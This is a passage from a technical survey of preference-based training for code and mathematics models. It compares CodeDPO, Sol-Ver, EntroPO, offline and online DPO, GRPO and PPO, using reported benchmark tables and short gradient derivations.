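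Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *CodeDPO*, used a finer version of this idea to build preference pairs. Their scoring is modelled on PageRank, the algorithm that ranks a web page by the rank of the pages linking to it. A test earns credit from the programs that pass it, and a program earns credit from the tests it passes. Write $C_i$ for the score of program $i$ and $T_j$ for the score of test $j$. All scores start at 1, and each update changes the tests first and then the programs:

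$$T_j\leftarrow(1-d)\,T_j+d\!\!\sum_{i\text{ passes }j}\!\!C_i,\qquad C_i\leftarrow(1-d)\,C_i+d\!\!\sum_{i\text{ passes }j}\!\!T_j$$

The number $d$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the new evidence relative to the old score. In the paper's example, $d=0.5$. Program 1 passes tests 1 and 2, program 2 passes only test 1, and program 3 passes only test 3.

| | Start | After one update | After two updates |
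|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Test 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.375 |
| Test 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Program 1 | 1 | 1.75 | 2.69 |
| Program 2 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| Program 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Two programs pass test 1, so its score becomes 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1 + 1) = 1.5. Program 1's score then becomes 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1.5 + 1) = 1.75. The second update raises program 1's score to 0.5 × 1.75 + 0.5 × (2.25 + 1.375), or about 2.69. Programs 2 and 3 each pass one test, so counting passed tests would tie them. The mutual scores rank program 2 higher because program 1 also passes the test that program 2 passes.

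In the experiments, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 wrote 15 programs and 15 tests for each problem, and the researchers updated the scores ten times with $d=0.85$. A test that every program passes adds the same amount to every program's score, so it gives none of them a direct advantage. The researchers then paired high-scoring programs with low-scoring ones and dropped pairs whose scores were too close. This produced 93,000 pairs for correctness and 21,000 for speed, and cost about \$80 in total.

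To see whether the scoring mattered, Zhang and colleagues trained on pairs chosen in several ways from generated programs and tests. The table gives accuracy (%) on HumanEval.

| How they ranked the programs | DeepSeekCoder-1.3B | MagiCoder-S-DS-6.7B |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 31.5 | 73.2 |
| At random | 21.3 | – |
| Passes all generated tests or not | 34.8 | 76.2 |
| Number of generated tests passed | 37.2 | 78.7 |
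| CodeT's product | – | 76.2 |
| Mutual scores | 42.1 | 83.5 |

The all-tests rule, the standard choice when tests are reliable, did worse here than counting passes. One wrong test is enough to reject every correct program. If each of 15 tests independently had a 10% chance of being wrong, all 15 would be right only 21% of the time. Random pairs lowered the small model's score by ten points, so the order of the programs mattered in this experiment.

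Much of the gain comes from distillation, however, because a stronger model wrote the programs. Fine-tuning DeepSeekCoder-1.3B on just the top-ranked programs raised its score from 31.5% to 39.0%, and DPO added only the remaining 3 points of the 10.5-point improvement. On LiveCodeBench, the method raised DeepSeekCoder-6.7B from 39.9% to 51.9% on easy problems and from 7.4% to 12.2% on medium ones, but the model still solved under 1% of the hard ones.

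The variety of problems may matter as much as the ranking. Zhang and colleagues reproduced Code-Optimise, whose pairs all came from MBPP, on eight models. It improved MBPP accuracy for seven of them but HumanEval accuracy for only two. Zhang and colleagues were working on a competing project and may not have tuned the method well, and Gee and colleagues did report gains on HumanEval in the original paper.

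The speed gains were also larger than Code-Optimise's, although the two projects used different tests and measures of speed, so their percentages are not directly comparable. The trained models' programs ran 1.25 to 1.45 times as fast on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, and between 20% and 45% of them became at least 10% faster.

### Training one model to write both

CodeDPO improves only the programs, so the quality of the tests limits what it can achieve. In *Learning to Solve and Verify*, Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to write both better tests and better programs, using only its own output. This was necessary because the model wrote poor tests. On MBPP, it wrote a correct program for 38.6% of problems but a fully correct set of tests for only 18.6%. Reasoning step by step and taking a majority vote on each expected output raised the share of problems with fully correct tests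 to 31.4%. Even then, using the tests to choose among several programs gave 35.0% accuracy, lower than taking the model's first program.

The method, called Sol-Ver, repeats the following steps:

1. *Write problems.* The model invents problems from snippets of open-source code, about 103,000 in all.
2. *Write programs and tests.* For each problem, the model samples several programs. It also writes test inputs and votes on the output each should produce. The researchers select tests that reach many branches of the code and have varied outputs, so that a program can't pass by always returning the same value.
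3. *Look for agreement.* If at least one program passes all the tests, they treat both the program and the tests as correct.
4. *Build pairs.* A program that fails the agreed tests becomes a rejected program. A test with the same input but a different expected output becomes a rejected test.
5. *Train.* The model first fine-tunes on the agreed programs and tests, then trains on the pairs with DPO.

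In the first round, only 45% of problems gave an agreed program and set of tests. To recover some of the rest, the researchers accepted a chosen program that passed only some of its tests, as long as it passed more than the rejected one. The table gives accuracy (%) after DPO.

| Chosen program must pass | Pairs | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tests | 12,525 | 40.8 | 26.0 |
| More than 75% | 13,158 | 40.8 | 26.2 |
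| More than 50% | 20,457 | 37.0 | 25.8 |
| More than 0% | 25,525 | 36.0 | 22.4 |

A threshold of 75% did no harm, but it added only 5% more pairs. The lower thresholds added many more and pushed MBPP accuracy below the untrained model's 38.6%. Doubling the number of pairs did harm once the chosen programs became unreliable. This seems to conflict with CodeDPO's result, where counting passes beat the all-tests rule. One likely reason is that CodeDPO compared the best of 15 programs with the worst, whereas the loosest setting here accepted any program that passed a single test, as long as another passed fewer.

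Choosing the lowest-scoring program as the rejected one did not help. With the 75% threshold, it gave 39.0% on MBPP, compared with 40.8% when the rejected program was a random lower-scoring one.

Over three rounds, accuracy rose from 38.6% to 41.0% on MBPP and from 18.2% to 27.2% on LiveCodeBench. Most of the LiveCodeBench gain came from the first round of fine-tuning, which raised accuracy to 24.9% before any DPO. On MBPP, that fine-tuning had no effect and DPO added 2.2 points. Test writing improved more, with the share of correct expected outputs rising from 42.7% to 51.8% on MBPP and doubling on LiveCodeBench.

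### When program and test share a mistake

Agreement between programs and tests is good evidence only if they fail independently. When the same model writes both, it can misread the problem in the same way twice. Chen and colleagues give an example from HumanEval. The task is to sort a list in ascending or descending order depending on whether "sum( first index value, last index value)" is odd or even. The sum should include only the first and last numbers, but the model often added up the whole list. Four such programs agreed with 138 tests and scored 4 × 138 = 552, while three correct programs agreed with 158 tests and scored 474. A preference pair built from these scores would have a wrong program as chosen and a correct one as rejected.

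Mutual scoring doesn't remove the problem and can make it worse. Suppose two wrong programs both pass the same two wrong tests, while one correct program passes one correct test. With $d=0.5$, the wrong programs each score 2 after one update and 3.75 after two, while the correct program stays at 1. The updates give the highest scores to the largest group of programs and tests that agree, even if they are wrong.

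Such cases were common for the weaker models of 2022. With one Codex model, CodeT had a correct program available but ranked another group of programs first on 53 of HumanEval's 164 problems. Chen and colleagues attributed about a fifth of these to causes such as ambiguous problem descriptions and missed corner cases, and the rest to the model misunderstanding the task.

One remedy is to use tests from a better model. The 6-billion-parameter InCoder improved from 34.4% to 50.3% on MBPP when tests written by the strongest Codex model replaced its own. Training the tester can also help. Over Sol-Ver's three rounds, the share of wrong MBPP programs that passed the model's tests fell from 12.8% to 9.6%. Lin and colleagues measured this against human-written tests, because otherwise a mistake made in both a program and its generated tests would look like success. A developer who relies on generated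 tests therefore still needs a small set of trusted ones for evaluation.

### Repository-level tasks and stronger models

Fixing a bug in a real project takes an agent many steps, such as searching files, editing code and running commands. Few attempts produce a final patch that passes the project's tests, and a preference pair contains one whole attempt that does and one that doesn't.

*Agent-RLVR* (Da, Wang et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on 817 such tasks. The model solved 16.9% of them on an average pass. After a failure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet used the reference patch and the error output to write a hint, such as a plan or the file to edit. With hints, the model solved 20.3%, and each success could be paired with a failed attempt made without a hint. *STaR* used recorded answers in much the same way.

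Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization*, were more concerned that DPO makes an agent's attempts too alike, which wastes effort when the agent tries a task several times. Their loss, EntroPO, replaces DPO's single $\beta$ with two numbers: $\zeta=0.11$ multiplies the policy's log-probabilities and $\gamma=0.10$ the reference model's. The ideal policy becomes

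$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma/\zeta}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\zeta}\Big)$$

If one correct solution is 100 times as likely as another under the reference model, DPO's ideal policy keeps that ratio. EntroPO's ideal policy lowers it to about 66, which makes the rarer solution easier to find.

The table gives the percentage of issues solved on SWE-bench Verified with one attempt each.

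| Starting model | Method | Before | After fine-tuning | With preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Agent-RLVR | 9.4 | 20.8 | 22.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | EntroPO | 1.7 | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | EntroPO | 7.1 | 7.0 | 10.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | EntroPO | 37.7 | 43.8 | 49.8 |
| GLM-4.5-Air (106B) | EntroPO | 51.4 | 51.5 | 52.5 |

For the 72B Qwen model, fine-tuning on passing attempts produced most of the gain. DPO added 1.6 points, or eight issues out of 500, which is well within the error that Da and colleagues report. Without the hinted attempts, DPO reached only 19.8%, slightly below fine-tuning alone. Some of the training attempts came from Claude, so the model was partly learning from a stronger one.

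Qwen3-Coder-30B gained much more from its pairs, which added 6 points to its score after fine-tuning, although it was already a specialised coding model. Some of this gain may come from the model adapting to the agent software. Yu and colleagues used different agent software and a shorter context than the model's developers, and they note that this made its starting score lower than the developers had reported. A KTO version of the method, which needs less memory because it doesn't load two long attempts at once, reached 51.6%. It reached 59.4% with 16 attempts per issue and a procedure for picking the best.

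GLM-4.5-Air, the strongest starting model, gained only 1 point. Yu and colleagues attribute this to QLoRA, a memory-saving training method they used only for this model, so the result doesn't prove that strong models have little to gain. All of these scores are well below the current best. By July 2026, *SWE-Doctor* (2026), a method that guides existing models with tests that reproduce the bug, averaged 75.7% on the same benchmark.

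Gains on shorter but difficult problems have also been small. DPO on whole programs added at most 1.4 points to the scores of the specialised coding models that Nechnech and colleagues trained. Base models, such as the Qwen3-4B-Base that Oh and colleagues used, have more room to improve.

Preference pairs may mainly help already well-trained models succeed more consistently. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) compared DPO with fine-tuning on formal reasoning problems that a logic solver checks, a setting close to code. At 4 billion parameters, both versions solved the same 7,213 problems at least once, while 25 others were solved only by DPO and 8 only by fine-tuning. At 27 billion parameters, DPO solved only 7 problems that fine-tuning missed, but it scored higher on average accuracy and on consistency over four attempts.

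## Offline pairs and online training compared with the same checker

A developer with a checker can sample solutions once and train on the resulting pairs, or keep sampling as the model changes. Models trained on fresh solutions usually score higher, but the size of the gain is harder to determine because many experiments change other things at the same time.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

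The offline and online runs should start from the same model and use the same problems and checker. The offline pairs should contain the starting model's own solutions, because solutions from other sources have their own effects on the results. Both methods need similar care in tuning, and several training runs of each would show how much the results vary by chance.

Published comparisons often break one of these conditions. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Qwen3-0.6B scored 40.6 after DPO and 34.8 after GRPO, but the DPO run used 40,000 problems of mixed difficulty and the GRPO run used 7,500 easier ones. Rao and colleagues warn against reading the result as evidence that DPO beats well-tuned online training. *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compares the two methods on models of up to 14 billion parameters. Its DPO runs used 1,200 ready-made pairs,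 while the GRPO runs used the models' own solutions, so any difference in accuracy could come from the data.

Compute is the hardest condition to match. Suppose an online run makes 1,000 updates on 64 problems each and samples eight solutions per problem, for a total of 512,000 solutions. An offline run can make the same number of updates with only 64,000 solutions, by sampling eight for each of 8,000 problems and training on them eight times. A comparison with equal updates therefore gives the online run eight times as much sampling.

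*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) compares ordinary GRPO with a version that also rewards intermediate steps. Scoring the steps requires extra continuations, so the ordinary version could train three times as long with the same number of generated tokens. Which method does better can therefore depend on whether they are compared per update or per token. The paper counts every generated token, including those in discarded solutions, and also reports GPU-hours.

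### From offline to online in one set-up

Lanchantin and colleagues ran one of the cleanest comparisons of offline and online training. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on their filtered NuminaMath problems, checked the answers with Math-Verify, and varied how often they refreshed the model that generates the solutions. With 64 problems per update, a refresh every 100 updates means the same weights generate the solutions for 6,400 problems. The table gives accuracy (%), with the reported standard errors in brackets.

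| Training | MATH-500 | NuminaMath test set | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 (1.6) | 33.9 (0.6) | 23.7 (5.2) |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 (1.6) | 36.4 (0.6) | 28.8 (7.0) |
| DPO, refresh every 100 updates | 58.9 (1.2) | 39.3 (0.4) | 35.1 (5.3) |
| DPO, refresh every 10 updates | 57.2 (1.1) | 39.4 (0.5) | 31.4 (4.3) |
| Online DPO | 58.7 (1.2) | 39.6 (0.5) | 32.9 (5.2) |
| GRPO | 58.1 (1.3) | 38.8 (0.5) | 33.6 (5.1) |

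Offline DPO gained 6.3 points on MATH-500, while the four methods with fresher solutions gained between 9.8 and 11.5. On the 1,980-problem NuminaMath test set, offline DPO gained 2.5 points and the others 4.9 to 5.7. Refreshing every 100 updates worked about as well as refreshing at every update.

The standard errors in brackets seem to describe a single pass through each test set, since an error of about 5 points on AMC 2023 is roughly what one pass through its 40 problems would give. Lanchantin and colleagues sampled 50 solutions to every problem, so their averages should be more precise than that. Neither the standard errors nor the averaging accounts for variation between training runs. As a rough guide to its size, the GSM8K accuracy of a 1.5B model trained five times with DPO had a standard deviation of 2.3 points in Li (2026), *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*

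Differences of a point or two among the four fresher methods therefore mean little, and their ranking changes from one test to the next. Their advantage over offline DPO is more convincing because all four runs beat it on all three tests.

The offline run also differed from the other DPO runs in its reference model, which Lanchantin and colleagues kept fixed offline but updated in the other runs whenever they refreshed the model that writes solutions. Some of the gain could therefore come from the newer reference model. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) develops a related method, in which regular updates to the reference model raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 33.0% to 46.6%. But the GRPO run also kept its reference model fixed, though with a much weaker penalty ($\beta=0.001$ instead of 0.1), and it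 did as well as online DPO. Fresh solutions can evidently produce the gain without a fresh reference model.

All runs used 32 H200 GPUs for training and 8 for sampling. Lanchantin and colleagues give no running times, so the table doesn't show which method performs best with a fixed amount of compute. They point out that if the sampling model changes only every 100 updates, the developer can generate all the solutions for those updates in parallel. They also note that DPO trains on two solutions per problem, which takes less memory than training on a whole group. GRPO needed a fairly large group, reaching 55.7% on MATH-500 with four solutions per problem, 58.1% with eight and 57.6% with twelve.

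Fresh sampling also helped when a reward model replaced the checker. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's responses to everyday requests with a baseline's, offline DPO won 53.2% of comparisons, GRPO won 75.2% and online DPO won 83.1%.

### Why the choice of online loss mattered so little

The similar scores of online DPO and GRPO are less surprising once we compare their updates. Suppose $k$ of the $N$ solutions to a problem are right. Let $\bar g_+$ be the average gradient of the right solutions' log-probabilities and $\bar g_-$ the average for the wrong ones. The version of GRPO in this experiment didn't divide by the standard deviation, so each right solution has an advantage of $1-k/N$ and each wrong one $-k/N$. Adding up the group gives the update

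$$\frac{k(N-k)}{N}\,\big(\bar g_+-\bar g_-\big)$$

Now take the DPO loss averaged over every right–wrong pair, and suppose the reference model is a copy of the current policy. All margins are then zero, every pair has weight $\beta/2$, and the update is

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\big(\bar g_+-\bar g_-\big)$$

For any one problem, the GRPO and DPO losses push the model in the same direction, but they weight problems differently. With eight solutions, GRPO gives a problem a weight of 2 when four are right and 0.875 when only one is, while DPO weights both problems equally. One random pair produces the same DPO update on average, but with more noise. The match is close for online DPO here because the reference model changed at every update, though the comparison leaves out GRPO's small KL penalty.

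This fits two null results from Lanchantin and colleagues. They saw no substantial difference between using one random pair and using all pairs, which they call GroupDPO. They also saw no substantial change in the reward on held-out problems when they added the GRPO loss to the all-pairs loss with a weight of 0.01 or 0.001.

Two papers from 2026 report more benefit from combining the two losses. One of them, *AMIR-GRPO*, adds a preference loss to GRPO, based on the ranking of solutions within each group, and reports consistent gains over standard GRPO in mathematics. If the reference model is older than the policy, the margins are no longer zero and the two losses weight solutions differently, so combining them could help more.

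In *GroupDPO*, Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base online with eight solutions per problem and an answer checker. The table gives average accuracy (%) on six mathematics benchmarks. The last row covers three other losses that use the whole group of solutions.

| Loss | Without NLL term | With NLL term |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions only | 43.1 | – |
| DPO on one random pair | 43.5 | 45.7 |
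| DPO on all pairs | 45.9 | 46.6 |
| Other group losses | 44.1–46.6 | 47.3–47.6 |

Using all pairs gained 2.4 points without the NLL term and 0.9 with it. The NLL term helped every loss, and several runs without it collapsed after early gains. Leng and colleagues attribute the benefit of using all pairs to lower noise in each update. But they evaluated the model on mathematics every five sampling steps and reported its best checkpoint, which favours runs that fluctuate, so gaps of about a point are weak evidence. Lanchantin and colleagues saw no benefit from the NLL term, but their losses do not divide log-probabilities by solution length, as Leng and colleagues' do. The checkpoint selection, the length division or the different starting model could explain the disagreement.

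### Shrinking solutions and falling entropy

Online DPO can fail in ways that don't show up in the final scores. Lanchantin and colleagues often saw training diverge suddenly. It became more stable when they raised epsilon, a constant in the Adam optimiser that keeps updates small when gradients are close to zero.

The collapse into very short solutions, described earlier for runs with a fixed reference model, was also more likely with faster training. The researchers suspect this was partly because the starting model's solutions tended to be either very short or very long. Since the short ones were more often right, a policy could earn more reward at first by switching to them, even on problems that need long solutions. Dividing the GRPO loss by solution length also made training less stable, perhaps because it weakens the gradients of long solutions.

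A second problem, falling *entropy*, can develop while the average length stays steady. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. If two tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 0.69, and if one has a probability of 99% and the other 1%, it is 0.06. Averaged over the tokens in sampled solutions, entropy fell substantially under GRPO and under both online and semi-online DPO. Lower entropy makes solutions more alike, as also happens in repeated rounds of DPO.

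Offline DPO showed no such fall, but the solutions measured in that run all came from the starting model, so they could not reveal whether the trained model's own output had become less varied. To counter the fall in the other runs, Lanchantin and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewards higher entropy. They tried weights between 0.0001 and 0.0005 but had difficulty keeping entropy stable throughout training.

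### PPO and DPO on competition programming

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* reports a much larger gap. The researchers fine-tuned Code Llama models on APPS and CodeContests, then trained them further with PPO or DPO. In PPO training, a program earned a reward of 10 if it passed all the tests and 0 otherwise.

The APPS experiments used only iterative DPO. The model wrote five programs per problem, and each was labelled right or wrong by whether it passed the tests. If none passed, as happened for many problems, a correct program from the dataset was used as the chosen response. The CodeContests experiments used both ordinary DPO on the dataset's own programs and iterative DPO.

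The table gives the percentage of problems solved by the 34B model. On APPS, the model has five attempts. On CodeContests, it writes 1,000 programs, tries them on the public tests and submits ten for the hidden tests.

| Training | APPS: introductory | APPS: interview | APPS: competition | CodeContests: validation | CodeContests: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 | 10.3 | 15.2 |
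| DPO | – | – | – | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2 | 9.3 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| PPO | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 | 19.7 | 22.4 |

PPO more than doubled the score on the hardest APPS problems, while iterative DPO did worse than fine-tuning at every model size. After ordinary DPO, the model often wrote meaningless fragments of code. On introductory problems, PPO's score relative to fine-tuning improved with model size, from 0.6 points below at 7B to 2.7 above at 13B and 5.8 above at 34B.

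Both methods used the same starting models, problems and tests, but different training data and tuning. PPO learned only from the model's own programs, whereas many of DPO's chosen programs came from the dataset. The researchers trained PPO for 16 passes over the problems and DPO for one, because DPO was already making the model worse.

They also put a lot of work into PPO. Their first version used a batch size of 64 and solved 18.0% of introductory APPS problems, far fewer than iterative DPO. PPO reached 44.4% after they normalised the advantages, enlarged the batch and let the reference model slowly follow the policy. For DPO, they varied the batch size and $\beta$. Changing $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.2 made little difference. The 13B model averaged 12.0% to 12.6% on APPS with DPO, compared with 15.1% with PPO.

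A poor choice of $\beta$ therefore doesn't explain the failure, but the source of the programs might. In later experiments, pairs made entirely from a model's own programs improved coding scores, usually on easier problems. The earlier results are good evidence that well-tuned PPO can work on hard programming problems, but weaker evidence that checked pairs can't.

### Online-DPO-R1 and the weight of 30 problems

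In February 2025, shortly after *DeepSeek-R1* appeared, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with PPO, with iterative DPO, and by fine-tuning on correct solutions only. All three methods used problems from MATH and NuminaMath and a rule-based reward. In each round, iterative DPO paired the solutions with the highest and lowest rewards. They also fine-tuned the base model separately and applied DPO to the result. The scores (%) come from RLHFlow's *Online-DPO-R1*, the page that accompanies the released models.

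| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | 52.4 | 52.5 | 12.9 | 16.4 | 30.2 |
| Right solutions only | 20.0 | 77.6 | 55.0 | 30.5 | 38.7 | 44.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 26.7 | 76.8 | 62.5 | 30.9 | 37.9 | 47.0 |
| PPO | 43.3 | 79.4 | 62.5 | 33.1 | 40.7 | 51.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 20.0 | 73.2 | 62.5 | 30.5 | 35.6 | 44.4 |
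| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 30.0 | 84.4 | 62.5 | 33.5 | 48.4 | 51.8 |

PPO's average is 4.8 points higher than iterative DPO's, but about 3.3 of those points come from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. PPO solved 13 and DPO solved 8, a difference that would not be very unusual between two models of equal ability. Without AIME, PPO averages 53.9% and DPO 52.0%. PPO leads on three of the remaining four tests and ties on the other, so it may well have a real but small advantage.

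DPO after fine-tuning has the same average as PPO, but this is also partly due to AIME. Without that test, DPO after fine-tuning is 3.3 points ahead. Fine-tuning raised the model's average by 14.2 points, and DPO then added another 7.4. Whether PPO would have added more is unknown, because there is no PPO run from the same fine-tuned model.

DPO's lead over training only on correct solutions is similarly uncertain. It is 2.6 points overall but 1.6 without AIME, and DPO scored slightly lower on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench.

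### Comparisons from 2026

Li built a single code base for 51 training methods and ran eight of them on Qwen2.5 models, using GSM8K as the training set. The offline pairs came from the models' own solutions. The online method was a version of GRPO that sampled four solutions per problem. The GSM8K scores for the 1.5B model in the table are averages over three seeds. The MATH scores measure how well the training carried over to harder problems.

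| Training | GSM8K, 0.5B model | GSM8K, 1.5B model | MATH, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 31.2 | – |
| Fine-tuning on recorded solutions | 34.0 | 54.4 | 27.0 |
| Offline DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 26.5 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 26.6 |
| GRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | 26.6 |

On the 1.5B model, GRPO beat offline DPO by 8.9 points, far more than the variation of about 0.6 points between seeds for each method. The gap disappeared on MATH, and on the 0.5B model DPO did slightly better. Li suggests that the smaller model found too few correct solutions for online training to build on.

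Online sampling alone didn't guarantee success either. Two other variants of GRPO reached only 39.6% and 5.2% on GSM8K with the 1.5B model. The successful version took about six times as long as fine-tuning, so the 8.9-point gain does not come from a comparison at equal training time.

The GSM8K scores partly measure formatting. The untrained 3B model scored 10.7% when the evaluation required the expected format and 62.9% when it accepted answers in other forms. Formatting matters less at the 1.5B size, where the two kinds of score differed by less than 1.4 points.

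Li also trained the 1.5B model with 19 variants of the DPO loss, and none was significantly better than DPO itself. But the comparison could have missed real differences. With five seeds each and a strict correction for multiple comparisons, even the best variant's 4.1-point lead wasn't significant.

The experiments by Zhang and Zhang suggest that the cost of using old solutions depends on the loss. For each solution, their method calculates an adjusted reward:

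$$R_i=r_i-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}$$

The loss reaches zero when every solution to a problem has the same adjusted reward. For one right and one wrong solution, this happens at a margin of exactly $1/\beta$, so the method has a finite target, unlike DPO. In experiments, the model made between 8 and 128 updates before generating new solutions. GRPO's accuracy declined as this delay grew, while this method's accuracy held steady. The method also did better than GRPO when both trained on a fixed set of solutions.

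This adds to the work of Lanchantin and colleagues, who ran GRPO only with solutions from the current model. DPO's good results with a refresh every 100 updates don't mean that GRPO would tolerate the same delay.

### Which differences are solid

There is good evidence that small models learn mathematics better from fresh solutions than from a single fixed set of pairs. Fresh solutions did better in controlled experiments with both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, though the advantage ranged from about 2 to 9 points even on the problems closest to the training data. A better offline loss can shrink this advantage. For example, future policy approximation reached similar accuracy to the online method DAPO on MATH-500 in much less time.

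There is no reliable difference between online DPO and GRPO, or between refreshing DPO's solutions at every update and every 100 updates. PPO's lead over several rounds of DPO on mathematics is also doubtful, because it depends heavily on AIME in Online-DPO-R1, and the scores of DPO-VP and comparable online models were too close to rank. PPO's lead on competition programming is large, but it comes from a 2024 experiment that gave DPO less suitable data.

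These results may not carry over to models that reason at length. Lanchantin and colleagues limited training sequences to 2,048 tokens, and Leng and colleagues limited responses to 4,096. Wrong solutions from reasoning models are often longer than that, so limits like these would cut many of them off. Longer solutions also take more computing to sample, which strengthens the case for reusing them. *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* (2026) argues that offline reinforcement learning is a strong alternative for reasoning models, since the developer can generate solutions efficiently in a single batch and use them for many training runs. It also lists disadvantages, and concludes from them that the approach best suits models that already perform well. A strong model may gain less from generating new solutions throughout training, but testing this would require training the same reasoning model offline and online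 with the same total computing.

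## Why online training often does better

Online training draws each solution from the current policy, so a DPO update on the resulting pairs moves the model, on average, in the direction that raises the solve rate. Updates on pairs from older policies don't reliably do this, and the loss on those pairs can keep falling while the model gets worse.

### What a fresh pair does on average

Take one problem with solve rate $p$. Let $G_+$ be the average gradient of the log-probability over right solutions from the current policy, and $G_-$ the same average over wrong ones. Three steps connect these averages to $p$:

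1. The solve rate is the sum of the probabilities of all right solutions. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so $\nabla p=p\,G_+$.
2. The probabilities of all solutions, right and wrong, sum to one, so their gradients cancel: $p\,G_++(1-p)\,G_-=0$.
3. Solving for $G_-$ and subtracting it from $G_+$ gives $G_+-G_-=G_+/(1-p)=\nabla p/(p(1-p))$.

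If the reference model is a copy of the current policy, the margin is zero and a pair has weight $\beta/2$. For a random right solution and a random wrong one, the average DPO update is therefore

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,(G_+-G_-)=\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{\nabla p}{p(1-p)}=\frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The last expression contains the *log-odds* of success, which rise whenever $p$ rises.

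Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that several online reinforcement learning methods with right-or-wrong rewards follow the gradient of some increasing function of $p$, the probability of a correct answer to a given prompt. The methods differ in the weight they put on $\nabla p$.

| Method | Function of $p$ | Weight on $\nabla p$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.1$ | $p=0.9$ |
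|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on a fresh random pair | $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | $\frac{1}{p(1-p)}$ | 4 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| GRPO with a large group | $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ | $\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$ | 2 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Fine-tuning on fresh right solutions | $\log p$ | $\frac{1}{p}$ | 2 | 10 | 1.1 |
| Plain policy gradient | $p$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For a single problem, all four methods push the model in the same direction on average. With many problems, the weights determine which ones affect training most. Fine-tuning on correct solutions gives the most weight to hard problems, while DPO and GRPO give more weight to hard and easy problems than to those in the middle. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the gradient for the $\log p$ row as the sum, over every $k$, of the gradient of pass@k divided by $k$.

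The DPO row exaggerates the difference because it counts only problems that have already yielded a pair. With eight samples, a problem with $p=0.1$ yields a pair 57% of the time, so its average weight is 0.57 × 11.1, or 6.3. The same calculation gives 4.0 at $p=0.5$ and 7.8 at $p=0.01$, and the weight never exceeds 8. Relative to the plain policy gradient, DPO with eight samples therefore weights one problem at most about twice as heavily as another. The version of GRPO that Lanchantin and colleagues used has the same weights as the plain policy gradient, so this small difference helps explain why it scored about the same as online DPO.

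It is unclear which weighting is best. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any function to $p$ itself, and point out that a sufficiently flexible model would reach $p=1$ on every problem under all of them. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) compares GRPO with Dr. GRPO, a variant that drops the division by the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO had the higher average pass@k, for $k$ from 1 to 256, in three comparisons, with 89.3% against 88.8%, 28.5% against 27.7%, and 83.4% against 79.2%. Dr. GRPO also changes how solution length affects the loss, so even the largest gap may not come from the weights.

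Log-odds also describe how slowly solve rates rise on hard problems. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) analyses idealised updates in which each step adds to the log-odds of solving a problem. Adding 1 raises a solve rate of 0.5 to 0.73, but a rate of 0.1 only to 0.23 and a rate of 0.01 only to 0.027.

### Is GRPO a form of DPO?

Some researchers go further and treat the two methods as essentially the same. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, whose subtitle is "Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO", split each group into right and wrong solutions. If $\hat p$ is the share that are right, and $\bar g_+$ and $\bar g_-$ are the average gradients of the two kinds, the GRPO update before any clipping is proportional to

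$$\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}\;(\bar g_+-\bar g_-)$$

*When Right Meets Wrong* (Li, Lan and Qi, 2026) derives the same form and shows that the difference is an average over every right–wrong pair in the group. *SPS* (2026) also adopts this form. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (Truong, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) concludes that DPO and GRPO have the same gradient on a pair, up to a positive weight, when rewards only mark answers as right or wrong and GRPO's limit on each update doesn't apply.

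On this view, the group is useful mainly for supplying pairs, not for estimating the solve rate accurately. Wu and colleagues also explain why contrasting right and wrong solutions helps. Two solutions to the same problem share much of their text, so the random variation in their gradients is correlated, and subtracting one from the other removes some of it. If both gradients have the same variance and a correlation of 0.8, their difference has only 40% of that variance. With a correlation below 0.5, subtraction would add noise. The similarity between right and wrong solutions, which causes interference in offline DPO, can therefore make online updates more precise.

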